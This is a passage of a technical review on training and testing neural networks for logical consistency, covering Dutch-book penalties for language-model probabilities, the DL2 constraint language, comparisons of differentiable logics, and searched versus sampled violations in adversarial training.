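Large language models answer questions far more accurately than the networks of 2018, but they still contradict themselves. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with several logically related forms of the same question, such as a double negation or a contrapositive ("if not B, then not A" for "if A, then B"). GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the base questions correctly but was consistent across all forms for only 60.3 percent of them. With step-by-step reasoning, consistency rose to 85.4 percent. Changing a sentence to the passive voice caused contradictions less often than the hardest logical change, by 26.3 percentage points.

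For probabilities, economists can compute the worst violation exactly. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists only if the stated probabilities contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 to a range just below zero, 0.3833 to the range just above it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor who buys bets on the two separate ranges and sells a bet on the combined range gains 0.0334 in every outcome, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

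A linear program finds the most profitable combination of bets for any fixed list of questions. The average profit per unit staked was 0.002 for the most coherent model and 0.199 for the least coherent, although the models' forecasts were similarly accurate. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the profit tenfold. The linear program is an exact adversary over bets, but it doesn't search for questions on which a model would do worse. Andrews and Sarkar wrote the questions in advance, and they did not train any model on the results.

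### Training on sampled contradictions

Several recent methods train language models to be more consistent, most of them with an average-case penalty. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe many of these methods with a single formula, the expected consistency of the model's answers to related inputs. They recommend combining this objective with an ordinary training loss to avoid trivial solutions such as evasive answers.

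*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's behavior agree with its own description of that behavior. The model states a rule for a category of requests, such as when it will refuse, and separately answers requests from that category. A group of language-model judges scores whether the answers follow the rule. Training the behavior reduced the failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0 to 0.5 percent. The 756 training requests came from an existing dataset, and the method did not search for requests that would make the model break its rule.

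*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, to make a model's verdict on a set of rules consistent with its verdicts on the individual rules. Supervised training worked poorly in early experiments because the models contradicted themselves so often that consistent examples were hard to generate. Other methods start from rules or examples supplied in advance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LoCo-LMs, which raises the probability that a model's beliefs satisfy given constraints, and REPAIR, which adds logically consistent comparisons to the training data. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares four ways of training on negated prompts.

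Consistency can also improve without a rule penalty. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes made a model's probabilities more consistent, although consistency was not part of the reward. Andrews proposes using the profit from the best Dutch book as a training penalty, but does not test it.

### A betting adversary

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested a penalty of this kind. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.8 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation. A bettor can sell a bet on each for a total of 1.3 and will have to pay out exactly 1, because one of the two must be true. The guaranteed profit is 0.3 on a stake of two units, or 0.15 per unit:

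$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,p(a) + p(\text{not } a) - 1\,\big|$$

A second kind of bet compares the model's probabilities for the same statement in a Russian and an English question format, and earns half the difference.

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on true and false statements built from templates. Half of the runs with the profit penalty collapsed. The model could make the bets worthless by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that fitted each other but had little to do with the truth. The next experiment added a loss, called the anchor, that ties the probabilities to the truth where it is known. The table gives the profits on new statements after training with different losses, averaged over runs:

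| Training | Negation bets, median profit | Two-format bets, mean profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Task loss | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task loss and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task loss, anchor and profit penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The model trained with all three losses answered 84.8 percent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2 percent for the model trained with only the task loss. It also became more consistent on transitivity, even though training did not penalize transitivity violations. The anchor accounts for part of the improvement on negation but none of the improvement across formats.

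Dragonevskiy calls the penalty an exact adversary because the formula gives the best bet on any pair of statements. However, the training procedure samples the pairs from templates instead of searching for them, and it averages the profit over the sample, so the penalty is average-case. Removing the penalty from the experiment tests whether a rule loss helps, but it doesn't test the effect of a search.

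A later experiment replaced the formula with a small network that learned to divide its stake among eight bets. Four were genuine, and the other four paired unrelated statements, so they could never guarantee a profit. Without labels to tell them apart, the network learned to put about 75 percent of its stake on the genuine bets, which shows that a learned adversary can recognize where a rule applies. Training the language model against this network gave about the same profits as before, 0.000 on negation and 0.041 across formats. Because the network had only eight bets to choose from, the experiment provides little evidence about whether an adversary would find violations that sampling misses.

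Training with an average-case penalty seems to leave violations that a worst-case search could target. On a second model, Phi-3.5, the median profit on negation bets fell almost to zero, while the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. The profit on one bet cannot exceed 0.5, so at least 15 percent of the test pairs must still have broken the rule. If half of the pairs have a profit near zero, the other half must average about 0.15, which means the penalty repaired the typical pair but left a group of bad ones.

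These results need independent confirmation because the paper has one author, has not been peer reviewed, and tests only text from templates. With a larger Qwen model of 7 billion weights, one of four runs collapsed at the original settings, though four exploratory runs with other settings did not. Before training, the larger model also gave most of its answers a probability near 1, whether they were right or wrong, which makes it easy to achieve low profits on many bets.

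### Why text is hard to search

None of these experiments edits free text to find the input on which a large language model most violates a rule, then trains the model on that input. Pres, Li and colleagues propose a similar method, in which a model writes prompts intended to make it break a given rule and is then trained on the prompts that succeed. They present it as a possible application and report no results.

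The number of possible edits is one obstacle. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a sentence of 15 words has about 450,000 variants that differ in one word and almost 100 billion that differ in two. The model has to process every candidate the adversary compares. Gradients with respect to the word vectors can help identify promising changes, but a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

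Most edits also damage the sentence. *NatLogAttack* (2023), which introduces a method for attacking inference networks with logically controlled edits, gives examples from earlier attacks that were supposed to preserve the entailment from "Betty lives in Berlin" to "Betty lives in Germany". One attack produced "Betty animation in Germany", which is meaningless. Another produced "Betty dies in Germany", which is fluent but no longer follows from the first sentence. A third changed the location to Prague. A language model can filter out the meaningless sentence, but checking fluency does not detect a change in the logical relation.

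The symmetry of contradiction holds for any two sentences, so the adversary of Minervini and Riedel could edit freely without knowing the right answers. But a rule about negations or paraphrases applies only if one sentence is the negation or paraphrase of the other, and a single edit can destroy that relation. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (2022), which trains a text generator to find weaknesses in networks that reason over written rules, also describes controlling such shifts in meaning as a particular challenge. Dragonevskiy avoids the problem by using templates, which fix the relation in advance but limit the search to a narrow kind of text.

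Another language model could check the relation between edited sentences, but an adversary would tend to find the pairs it misjudges. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one edited pair in a hundred as a paraphrase, and the model being trained truly breaks the rule on one pair in a thousand. If the model correctly gives different answers to the wrongly accepted pairs, about ten of every eleven apparent violations are the checker's errors. Training on those errors would teach the model to treat different statements as equivalent.

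## Experiments on image classifiers with the DL2 constraint language

Images are easier to search than text because a small step along a gradient leads to another image. Fischer and colleagues used this in their DL2 language, which lets a user search for an input to a trained network that meets some condition, or state rules that a network should learn during training. Both uses translate the condition or rule into a loss, where zero means that it holds.

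### Searching a finished network

A DL2 query resembles a query in the database language SQL. One published example looks for an image that a classifier labels "truck" (class 9), although it differs only slightly from a given photograph of a deer:

| Part of the query | Meaning | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| `find i[32, 32, 3]` | an image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colors | 3,072 unknown numbers |
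| `i in [0, 255]` | every number is a valid pixel value | 6,144 comparisons |
| `class(NN(i)) = 9` | the network's raw score for "truck" exceeds every other score | 9 comparisons |
| `‖i - deer‖∞ < 25` | no pixel value differs from the deer's by 25 or more | 1 comparison |
| `‖i - deer‖∞ > 5` | some pixel value differs by more than 5 | 1 comparison |

DL2 leaves the 6,144 comparisons for valid pixel values out of the loss and passes them to the solver as bounds, so 11 terms remain. Suppose that for the deer photograph itself, the raw scores are 9 for "deer", 6 for "horse", 4 for "truck" and less than 4 for everything else. The class condition then contributes (9 − 4) + (6 − 4) = 7 to the loss and the minimum distance contributes 5, for a total of 12. In practice, DL2 also splits the upper limit on the distance into one comparison per pixel value, because the largest change alone would give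 a gradient for only one pixel at a time.

The solver, L-BFGS-B, is a standard optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and keeps every variable within its bounds. It stops when the loss reaches zero, meaning it has found a solution, or when time runs out. If it makes no progress for a while, DL2 restarts it from a new point. L-BFGS-B is slower than plain gradient descent, but this matters less for a query, which involves a single input rather than a batch of training examples.

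Fischer and colleagues tested 18 query templates on five image datasets, with ten queries per template and a two-minute limit per query. Some templates are for finding an image close to a given one, and others for finding an image that two networks classify differently. The published counts add up to 835 solved queries out of 880. Excluding one template that only runs a network on an image, the total is 785 out of 830, or about 95 percent.

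The failures are concentrated in a few query templates. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, DL2 solved only 2 of the 30 queries that limited the distance from a given image, but 129 of the other 130. The image returned for a solved query can be checked, whereas a failure shows only that the search found nothing in two minutes. Fischer and colleagues say they do not know whether the unsolved queries have solutions. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers usually have misclassified images very close to correctly classified ones, so many of these failures probably reflect a weak search. The distance limit alone adds about 150,000 comparisons to the loss for an ImageNet image.

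### Rules for training images and rules for their neighborhoods

For training, Fischer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rules. Rules marked T apply only to images in the training set and need no adversary. Rules marked G apply to every valid image in a neighborhood, which the adversary has to search:

| Rule | T | G |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | If two training images are close, the network's output probabilities for them are similar. | Everywhere in the box around an image, the log-probability of the correct label exceeds δ. |
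| Lipschitz | The raw scores of two training images differ by less than L times the distance between the images. | The same holds for any two points in the boxes around the two images. |
| Class similarity | For a car, the raw score for "truck" exceeds that for "dog" by more than δ. | The same holds everywhere in the box around the car. |
| Segment | (none) | On the line between two training images with different labels, the output is close to a mixture of the outputs at the two ends. |

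The class similarity rule also has four parts for other animals and vehicles. In every experiment the training loss included the ordinary loss on labels. The table gives selected results in percent, before and after adding the rule, for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10:

| Rule | Dataset | Constraint accuracy | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness T | Fashion-MNIST | 94.50 → 98.36 | 92.33 → 88.13 |
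| Robustness G | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 → 99.95 | 92.18 → 92.18 |
| Lipschitz T | CIFAR-10 | 5.00 → 99.41 | 91.39 → 90.57 |
| Lipschitz G | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 → 99.55 | 92.11 → 92.05 |
| Lipschitz G | MNIST | 0.00 → 100.00 | 99.62 → 99.56 |
| Lipschitz G | Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 → 98.64 | 92.79 → 81.10 |
| Class similarity T | CIFAR-10 | 93.67 → 99.68 | 91.69 → 91.91 |
| Class similarity G | CIFAR-10 | 50.47 → 99.42 | 91.89 → 88.99 |
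| Segment G | MNIST | 17.58 → 42.19 | 98.27 → 97.60 |

Constraint accuracy rises in every row, while the loss in prediction accuracy ranges from zero to almost 12 points. Small differences are weak evidence because the CIFAR-10 networks trained without any rule range from 91.39 to 92.18 percent, and Fischer and colleagues do not report repeated runs. They also reported whichever of the last 25 epochs had the highest product of the two accuracies, which makes both figures slightly optimistic.

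Prediction accuracy also doesn't measure a network's confidence, because it only counts whether the correct class ranks first. On MNIST, the Lipschitz rule has L = 0.1. For a 3 and an 8 at a distance of 10 from each other, each image's margin is the correct digit's raw score minus the other digit's. The rule limits the sum of the two margins to √2 × 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.4, or about 0.7 each on average. At that margin, the network gives the correct digit only about twice the probability of the other one. A network that follows this rule therefore can't be confident in its predictions, even if 99.56 percent of them are right.

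The segment rule has the lowest constraint accuracy, although it should be the easiest to search. The adversary searches over only one number, the position on the line between two images, and a fine grid would come close to the exact maximum. The low accuracy therefore probably comes from the updates to the network's weights rather than the search. Fischer and colleagues gave this rule a weight of 0.01 in the loss, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for the other G rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

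The rules for T and G differ, so comparing their results does not show what the search contributes. Robustness T compares the outputs for two images, while robustness G concerns the probability of the correct label. The Lipschitz rules on MNIST use L = 1.0 for T and 0.1 for G. The closest match is the Lipschitz rule on CIFAR-10, where L is 1.0 and the weight in the loss is 0.1 in both cases. Even there, Fischer and colleagues report each network's results only on its own rule. Testing the T-trained network on the G rule would have shown how much training on the dataset's own images achieves without the search.

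### Why 99.95 percent is not robust accuracy

The most striking result is for robustness on CIFAR-10, where constraint accuracy rises from 0.00 to 99.95 percent and prediction accuracy stays at 92.18 percent. Given the settings in the appendix, the 99.95 percent cannot be the share of images that the network classifies correctly under attack.

The rule as printed has a radius of ε = 0.3 and a threshold of δ = 0.52. It requires a log-probability above 0.52, but the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. No network could satisfy that rule on any image, so the experiment must have used a different one. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, take 0.52 to be a threshold on the probability itself.

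With that reading, the two accuracies contradict each other. Each image lies in its own box, so a network that gives the correct label a probability above 0.52 throughout the box also classifies the original image correctly. If both figures refer to the same images, constraint accuracy cannot exceed 92.18 percent, but the published figure is almost eight points higher. The same problem occurs on Fashion-MNIST (99.91 against 92.93) and, with a smaller gap, on MNIST (99.96 against 99.60).

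One possible explanation is that the threshold applied to raw scores, as in the example that Fischer and colleagues use to explain their method. A network can add the same amount to all of its raw scores without changing any probability or prediction. It could then meet the threshold nearly everywhere and remain as easy to fool as before, which would also fit the unchanged prediction accuracy. Another possibility is that the adversary uses the correct label to decide how to change each image, and the network, after training on many such images, learned to recognize the label from the change.

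The radius is another reason for doubt. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 that researchers normally use on CIFAR-10. If two photographs have all their pixel values between 0.2 and 0.8, a uniform gray image of value 0.5 lies within that radius of both. If the photographs belong to different classes, the network can't give both labels a probability above 0.52 on the gray image, so it must break the rule for at least one of them. A score of 99.95 percent allows only five failures in 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10 probably contains more low-contrast photographs than that.

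Fischer and colleagues don't specify which search they used to measure constraint accuracy. During training on this rule, the adversary's search took seven steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 50 on the two simpler datasets. If the test used the same search, it measured accuracy only against the kind of attack the networks had trained against. Such a result can be very misleading, as it was for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack.

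### Two experiments without an adversary

Two of the best-known DL2 results involve no search, so they are evidence for penalizing rules but not for adversarial regularization.

The semi-supervised experiment uses CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups such as people or trees. A fifth of the training set is labelled, and another three fifths are used without labels. The rule requires the total probability of each group to be either very small or very close to 1, so a network can satisfy it while splitting its probability between "boy" and "man", but not between "boy" and "bicycle". Penalizing violations on the unlabelled images raised constraint accuracy from 74.80 to 90.85 percent and prediction accuracy from 45.20 to 47.40 percent. The penalty pushes each group's probability away from one half in whichever direction it already leans, so the network has to learn which group is correct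 from the labelled images.

In the other experiment, a network learns the distance from one node of a small graph to every other node without seeing any correct answers. The rule is that the starting node has distance 0, neighboring nodes differ by at most 1, and every node except the start has a neighbor one step closer. The formula printed in the paper requires only that such a neighbor exist somewhere in the graph, which many wrong answers would satisfy, but this is presumably a slip. The trained network's mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct distances and 0.668 for always answering 1. The intended rule works so well because only the correct distances satisfy it, so it can replace the labels, whereas rules such as symmetry or robustness leave most of the answer undetermined.

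### Other logics under the same training

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, pointed out that networks trained without rules already satisfied some of the T rules almost completely (94.50 percent for robustness on Fashion-MNIST and 93.67 percent for class similarity on CIFAR-10), which left little for DL2 to improve. To make the task harder, they trained on part of the data with 10 percent wrong labels. They compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics, which use degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and did not use an adversary.

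On CIFAR-10, a network trained without Flinkow and colleagues' class similarity rule satisfied it on 48.65 percent of test images. Training with DL2 raised this to 52.21 percent, and training with the best fuzzy logic raised it to 90.74 percent. The prediction accuracies of these two networks were nearly equal, at 78.55 and 78.31 percent. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that fuzzy logics are the better choice for "if … then" rules like this one, but they think a poor choice of λ most likely explains the difference. The results changed irregularly with λ, and finding a good value required training a network for each candidate.

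The 2024 study addressed both limitations. An algorithm called GradNorm adjusted the weights of the two losses during training, and an adversary searched the box around each image with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. Each network then faced two tests, one with a random point from each box and one with a search that ran for twice as many steps as in training. In the first two rules below, no output probability may move by more than 0.1 within the box. Flinkow and colleagues preferred this form to a threshold on the correct label because the ordinary loss already penalizes wrong labels. The table shows selected results in percent:

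| Rule | Logic | Prediction accuracy | Rule holds at random points | Rule holds at searched points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable output, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | none | 99.17 | 79.41 | 0.02 |
| | DL2 | 92.97 | 99.44 | 80.82 |
| | fuzzy | 91.02 | 100.00 | 93.47 |
| Stable output, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | none | 89.79 | 55.81 | 0.02 |
| | DL2 | 79.22 | 99.66 | 58.14 |
| | fuzzy | 75.23 | 99.55 | 86.89 |
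| Groups, traffic signs, ε = 16/255 | none | 98.66 | 96.64 | 63.61 |
| | DL2 | 98.27 | 98.77 | 88.61 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 98.05 | 98.95 | 94.21 |
| Class similarity, CIFAR-10, ε = 24/255 | none | 62.83 | 64.96 | 36.96 |
| | DL2 | 65.54 | 78.23 | 61.69 |
| | Gödel | 58.94 | 65.08 | 86.08 |
| | product | 13.06 | 99.93 | 13.25 |

The stable output rule is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", so the two logics differ only in how they measure a violation. If the limit is 0.1 and the output moves by a larger amount t, DL2's loss is t − 0.1. The fuzzy loss is (t − 0.1) / (t + 0.1), which has a slope of 5 just above the limit but only about 0.17 when t is 1. Training with the fuzzy loss therefore focuses more than DL2 on violations that are only slightly above the limit. This may be why the fuzzy loss does better in a test that counts violations regardless of size.

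On the traffic signs, all the logics scored within six points of one another. DL2 and the product logic, the two whose "and" is shadow-lifting, scored lowest in the searched test, with 88.61 and 92.77 percent. Shadow-lifting looked desirable in theory but brought no visible benefit here, and Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong gradients matter more.

The Gödel result on CIFAR-10 shows a flaw in the measurement. The network obeys the rule at 65.08 percent of random points but at 86.08 percent of searched points, although the search is supposed to find the worst ones. Any violation at a random point means that the image's box contains a violation, so at most about 65 percent of these images can have a box without violations. The adversary follows the gradient of the loss from the logic being tested, and Gödel's "if" has no gradient for its left-hand side. A logic can therefore get a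 high score because it weakens the search. A fair comparison would test all the networks with the same attack, or with several attacks, and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

The product logic fails differently. Its network satisfies the rule at almost every random point but predicts barely better than guessing among ten classes. Under the rule, for example, if "cat" has a probability of at least 0.1, then "dog" must be at least as probable as "frog". Flinkow and colleagues explain that the network learns to give "cat" a low probability even for cats, which makes the rule's condition false. Ten probabilities that sum to 1 can't all be below 0.1, but they can all be close to it. In that case a tiny change to the image can reverse the order of "dog" and "frog", which would explain the drop to 13.25 percent in the searched test.

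High prediction accuracy does not rule out such shortcuts either. One rule for MNIST says that if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the correct one must together have at least three times the probability of the odd digits. The second half of the rule is the same with "even" and "odd" exchanged. For four of the fuzzy logics, the condition of one half was false on every image and the condition of the other half was true on every image. The networks had learned to put most of their probability on digits of the same parity, whatever the image showed. They satisfied the rule at more than 99.5 percent of searched points and still predicted about 91 percent of digits correctly. For a 3, for example, such a network could give 0.25 to "3" and 0.15 to each of the five even digits. The rule then holds and the prediction is correct, although the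 network gives the even digits three times the probability of the odd ones.

### Searching larger regions

All of these adversaries search a small box around an image or a line between two images. The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues allows any box with separate lower and upper limits for each input. This changes little for images, but a controller's inputs are quantities such as speed and angle, and an engineer may want a rule to hold over their whole range. The framework translates the rule's condition on the inputs into a box and uses DL2 or another logic to translate the condition on the output into a loss.

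On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3 and a limit of 0.05 on the change in the output, the logics ranked differently than in the 2024 results. Networks trained with DL2 satisfied the rule at 92.38 percent of searched points, and those trained with the fuzzy logic at 92.18 percent, but prediction accuracy was 96.96 percent with DL2 and only 86.27 percent with the fuzzy logic. Which logic is better seems to depend on the rule and the settings.

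The second case study is a controller for a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. A small network receives six numbers that describe the drone's speed, rotation, angle and position. It returns the position of the drone's center of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193, which makes the drone pitch up or down so that it follows a straight sloping path. Its error is the root mean square difference from the desired output, and was 0.00036 without any rule. The other columns give the percentage of random and searched points at which the rule held:

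| Rule | No rule, random / searched | DL2, random / searched | Error with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path, pitch down | 96.88 / 34.38 | 100 / 98.44 | 0.00066 |
| Near the path at a suitable angle, keep the output moderate | 23.44 / 0 | 100 / 95.31 | 0.00104 |
| Just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up | 0 / 0 | 100 / 95.31 | 0.00123 |
| Near the path, change the output smoothly (Lipschitz, L = 0.3) | 57.81 / 0 | 100 / 71.88 | 0.00185 |

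The adversary is useful for testing here. Without training on the first rule, random points suggest that it holds almost everywhere, but the search finds violations in about two thirds of the cases. Training with the rules removes most of the violations the search can find, but the error roughly doubles for the first rule and grows fivefold for the last. An error of 0.00185 is about 15 percent of the controller's output range. A fuzzy logic reached 93.75 percent on the last rule, with an even larger error of 0.00217. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so the test probably had 64 cases, which would make the difference between 98.44 and 95.31 percent only two cases.

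Part of the added error may come from the boxes. Whether the drone is "far above the path" depends on both its height and its horizontal position, but a box needs fixed limits for each input. Flinkow and colleagues take the limit on height from the horizontal position in one data point, and as printed, the rule leaves the horizontal position free to vary within the box. If the data point is 30 meters along the path, where the path has descended to a height of −30, the box contains every height above −28 at every horizontal position. It includes the point 1 meter along at a height of −20, which is 19 meters below the path, and the rule requires the controller to pitch down there too. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that boxes cannot express limits that depend on another input, and that more exact shapes would take a lot of computation.

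## Comparisons of searched and sampled violations, with their cost

Searching for violations is worth its drawbacks when random samples would rarely find them. The clearest evidence comes from image classification. Under attack, networks trained on random changes to images fail on almost every image, while networks trained on changes found by a search of seven or ten steps still classify between 45 and 94 percent correctly. But searching makes each training step take several times to dozens of times as long, and the network often loses accuracy on unchanged images.

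### How often a random sample hits a violation

Suppose that violations fill a fraction q of the allowed set. The probability that n random samples include at least one violation is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each random sample has a probability q = 0.0001 of finding a violation, ten independent samples have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding at least one. An even chance requires about 6,900 samples, and a 95 percent chance requires about 30,000.

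Such small fractions are common when an input consists of many numbers. If a network breaks a rule only inside a sub-cube half as wide as the cube of allowed inputs, the violations fill 2⁻²⁰ of the allowed cube in 20 dimensions, or about one millionth. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the fraction is about 10⁻²³⁶, and no realistic amount of sampling will find a violation.

The success of a gradient search depends more on the slope of the violation loss than on the volume of the violating region. For example, suppose a score adds up 784 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and every pixel can change by at most ε. An adversary can move each pixel in the harmful direction and change the score by 784ε. In a random change, most of the 784 terms cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 16ε, or 2 percent of the maximum. Even the best of a million random changes reaches only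 about 10 percent. One gradient step can find the maximum because the gradient gives the harmful direction for every pixel. But if the violation loss is flat everywhere outside a small violating region, the gradient there is zero, and a search does no better than random sampling and takes more computation.

Sampling is enough when violations are common. Before regularization, Minervini and Riedel's networks broke the contradiction rule on 7 to 25 percent of random sentence pairs. Even at 7 percent, a batch of 32 pairs contains a violation about nine times out of ten. Sampling is also enough when rare failures do not matter. If changes to the input come from sensor noise and nobody is looking for a weakness, a violation that fills one ten-thousandth of the allowed set occurs about once in 10,000 uses. This may be acceptable in software that sorts photographs, but not in software that steers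 aircraft.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, distinguish between whether a violation exists, how easily an attacker can find one, and how often an average user encounters one. Their image classifiers satisfied one robustness rule at 100 percent of randomly sampled points and another at more than 98 percent. The researchers considered these results deceptively good and did not discuss them further. For smaller networks with ordinary training, the share of test images around which a solver could prove robustness was at most 1.5 percent.

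### Directed search in a chess engine

Search and sampling can also be compared as ways to test a finished model. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning, so the engine's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, should stay the same.

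In 200,000 random positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent but by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. Random sampling therefore finds a small inconsistency in about one of every 5 positions, on average, and a large one in about one of every 1,100.

Fluri and colleagues then replaced the random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies positions to increase the inconsistency. It needs no gradient, which suits chess because positions are discrete. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling in the strongest version of the engine compared. One run found a change in evaluation larger than 1, which random sampling never did. The factor of nine measures the search's efficiency only if both methods evaluated the same number of positions.

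The advantage of a search over random sampling should grow as models improve. When Fluri and colleagues let the engine examine eight times as many continuations per position, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Each evaluation also takes about eight times as much computation, so finding one failure by random sampling takes roughly 24 to 53 times as much. They did not train the engine on its failures, so the experiment does not show whether the extra failures would have helped repair it.

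### Training on random and on searched images

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, provide the cleanest comparison for training. They kept the network and the number of epochs fixed on each dataset and varied the training method. Among the methods in the table below, the only difference is how they choose the changed images. The rule is the one from ordinary adversarial training, that a small change must not alter the label. Each pixel may change by up to 0.3 on MNIST, and by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly:

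| Dataset | Training images | Unchanged | Random changes | Searched changes | At least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unchanged | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| | random changes | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| | one-step search | 84.96 | 84.65 | 43.50 | 82.85 |
| | ten-step search | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| SVHN | unchanged | 94.44 | 94.28 | 2.72 | 89.42 |
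| | random changes | 94.69 | 94.43 | 2.08 | 89.92 |
| | one-step search | 80.69 | 85.55 | 32.82 | 74.87 |
| | ten-step search | 91.19 | 91.29 | 44.89 | 83.82 |
| MNIST | unchanged | 99.37 | 98.82 | 0.01 | 96.66 |
| | random changes | 99.42 | 99.13 | 5.23 | 97.30 |
| | one-step search | 98.86 | 98.72 | 19.34 | 97.25 |
| | seven-step search | 99.16 | 99.10 | 94.45 | 98.34 |

On all three datasets, training on random changes gave almost no protection against changes found by a search. Training on changes found by a multi-step search raised accuracy under attack by more than 40 points on the CIFAR-10 photographs and by almost 90 on the MNIST digits. It lowered accuracy on unchanged images by about ten points on CIFAR-10, but by only a quarter of a point on MNIST. The test attack resembles the one used in training, so networks trained on searched changes would probably be less accurate under a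 stronger attack.

The last column matters more to a user who faces only random changes. There, the search raises the score by three points on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST but lowers it by six on SVHN. The 83.82 for SVHN also appears for another method in the same column and may be a copying error. But training on random changes is still ahead, at 92.01 against 89.68, if the requirement is 95 percent of random changes. These figures are approximate because the test draws only 100 changes per image. An image that the network misclassifies under 3 percent of changes still passes the 99 percent test about one time in five.

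Casadio and colleagues extended the comparison to penalties for breaking a rule. They trained two-layer networks on images of clothing and traffic signs. For some networks, they added two altered copies of each training image, changed either at random or by a one-step search. They trained others with DL2's loss for one of three robustness rules, computed at inputs found by projected gradient descent, and one more with ordinary adversarial training.

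When Casadio and colleagues attacked these networks, the ones trained with added images did worse than a network without robustness training, although searched images did less harm than random ones. Adversarial training gave the most protection. DL2's loss for a stable output gave somewhat less, but it preserved accuracy better. On traffic signs, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 92.4 to 83.5 percent, while the network trained with DL2's loss reached 93.3 percent. In a larger, 18-layer network, adding images improved robustness, but less than training with a rule did.

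These networks differ in both their inputs and their losses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the search. Every network with a rule loss was trained on searched inputs, and none was trained with the same loss at random points. The networks trained on added images may also have been at a disadvantage. *NLP Verification* (2024), a study of robustness in language networks, describes adversarial training as looking for new worst cases in every epoch, while augmentation adds synthetic examples to the data. If Casadio and colleagues computed the added images only once, those from the one-step search became outdated as the weights changed.

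There is therefore good evidence that searching for violations works better than sampling them for the rule that a label must not change. The evidence for other logical rules is indirect. For example, the comparison with KALE is indirect because the base models differ.

### Between the average and the worst case

A worst-case penalty can sacrifice accuracy to remove a violation that no user would ever meet. Robey and colleagues propose a compromise that tolerates violations on a chosen fraction ρ of the allowed set. Their ideal penalty is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most this fraction. Because this number is hard to optimize, they replace it with an upper bound, the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ. Financial analysts call this the conditional value at risk. In terms of the violation loss V, it equals

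$$\min_{\alpha} \Big[\, \alpha + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}_{z} \max(0,\; V(z) - \alpha) \,\Big]$$

With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as ρ approaches zero it approaches the maximum. The earlier example of 100 sentence pairs, with one violation of 0.70 and 99 of zero, shows how the possible penalties compare:

| Penalty | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.007 |
| Level exceeded by at most 5% of pairs | 0 |
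| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.14 |
| Logarithm of the mean exponential, t = 10 | 0.25 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.70 |

The logarithmic penalty and the q-norm come from older methods. The logarithmic penalty smooths the maximum over inputs much as Quantitative Linear Logic smooths it over the parts of a rule. Robey and colleagues object that the penalty's gradient becomes unstable for large t and that the q-norm is difficult to compute during training. Unlike ρ, t and q have no clear connection to the share of inputs on which the network will obey the rule.

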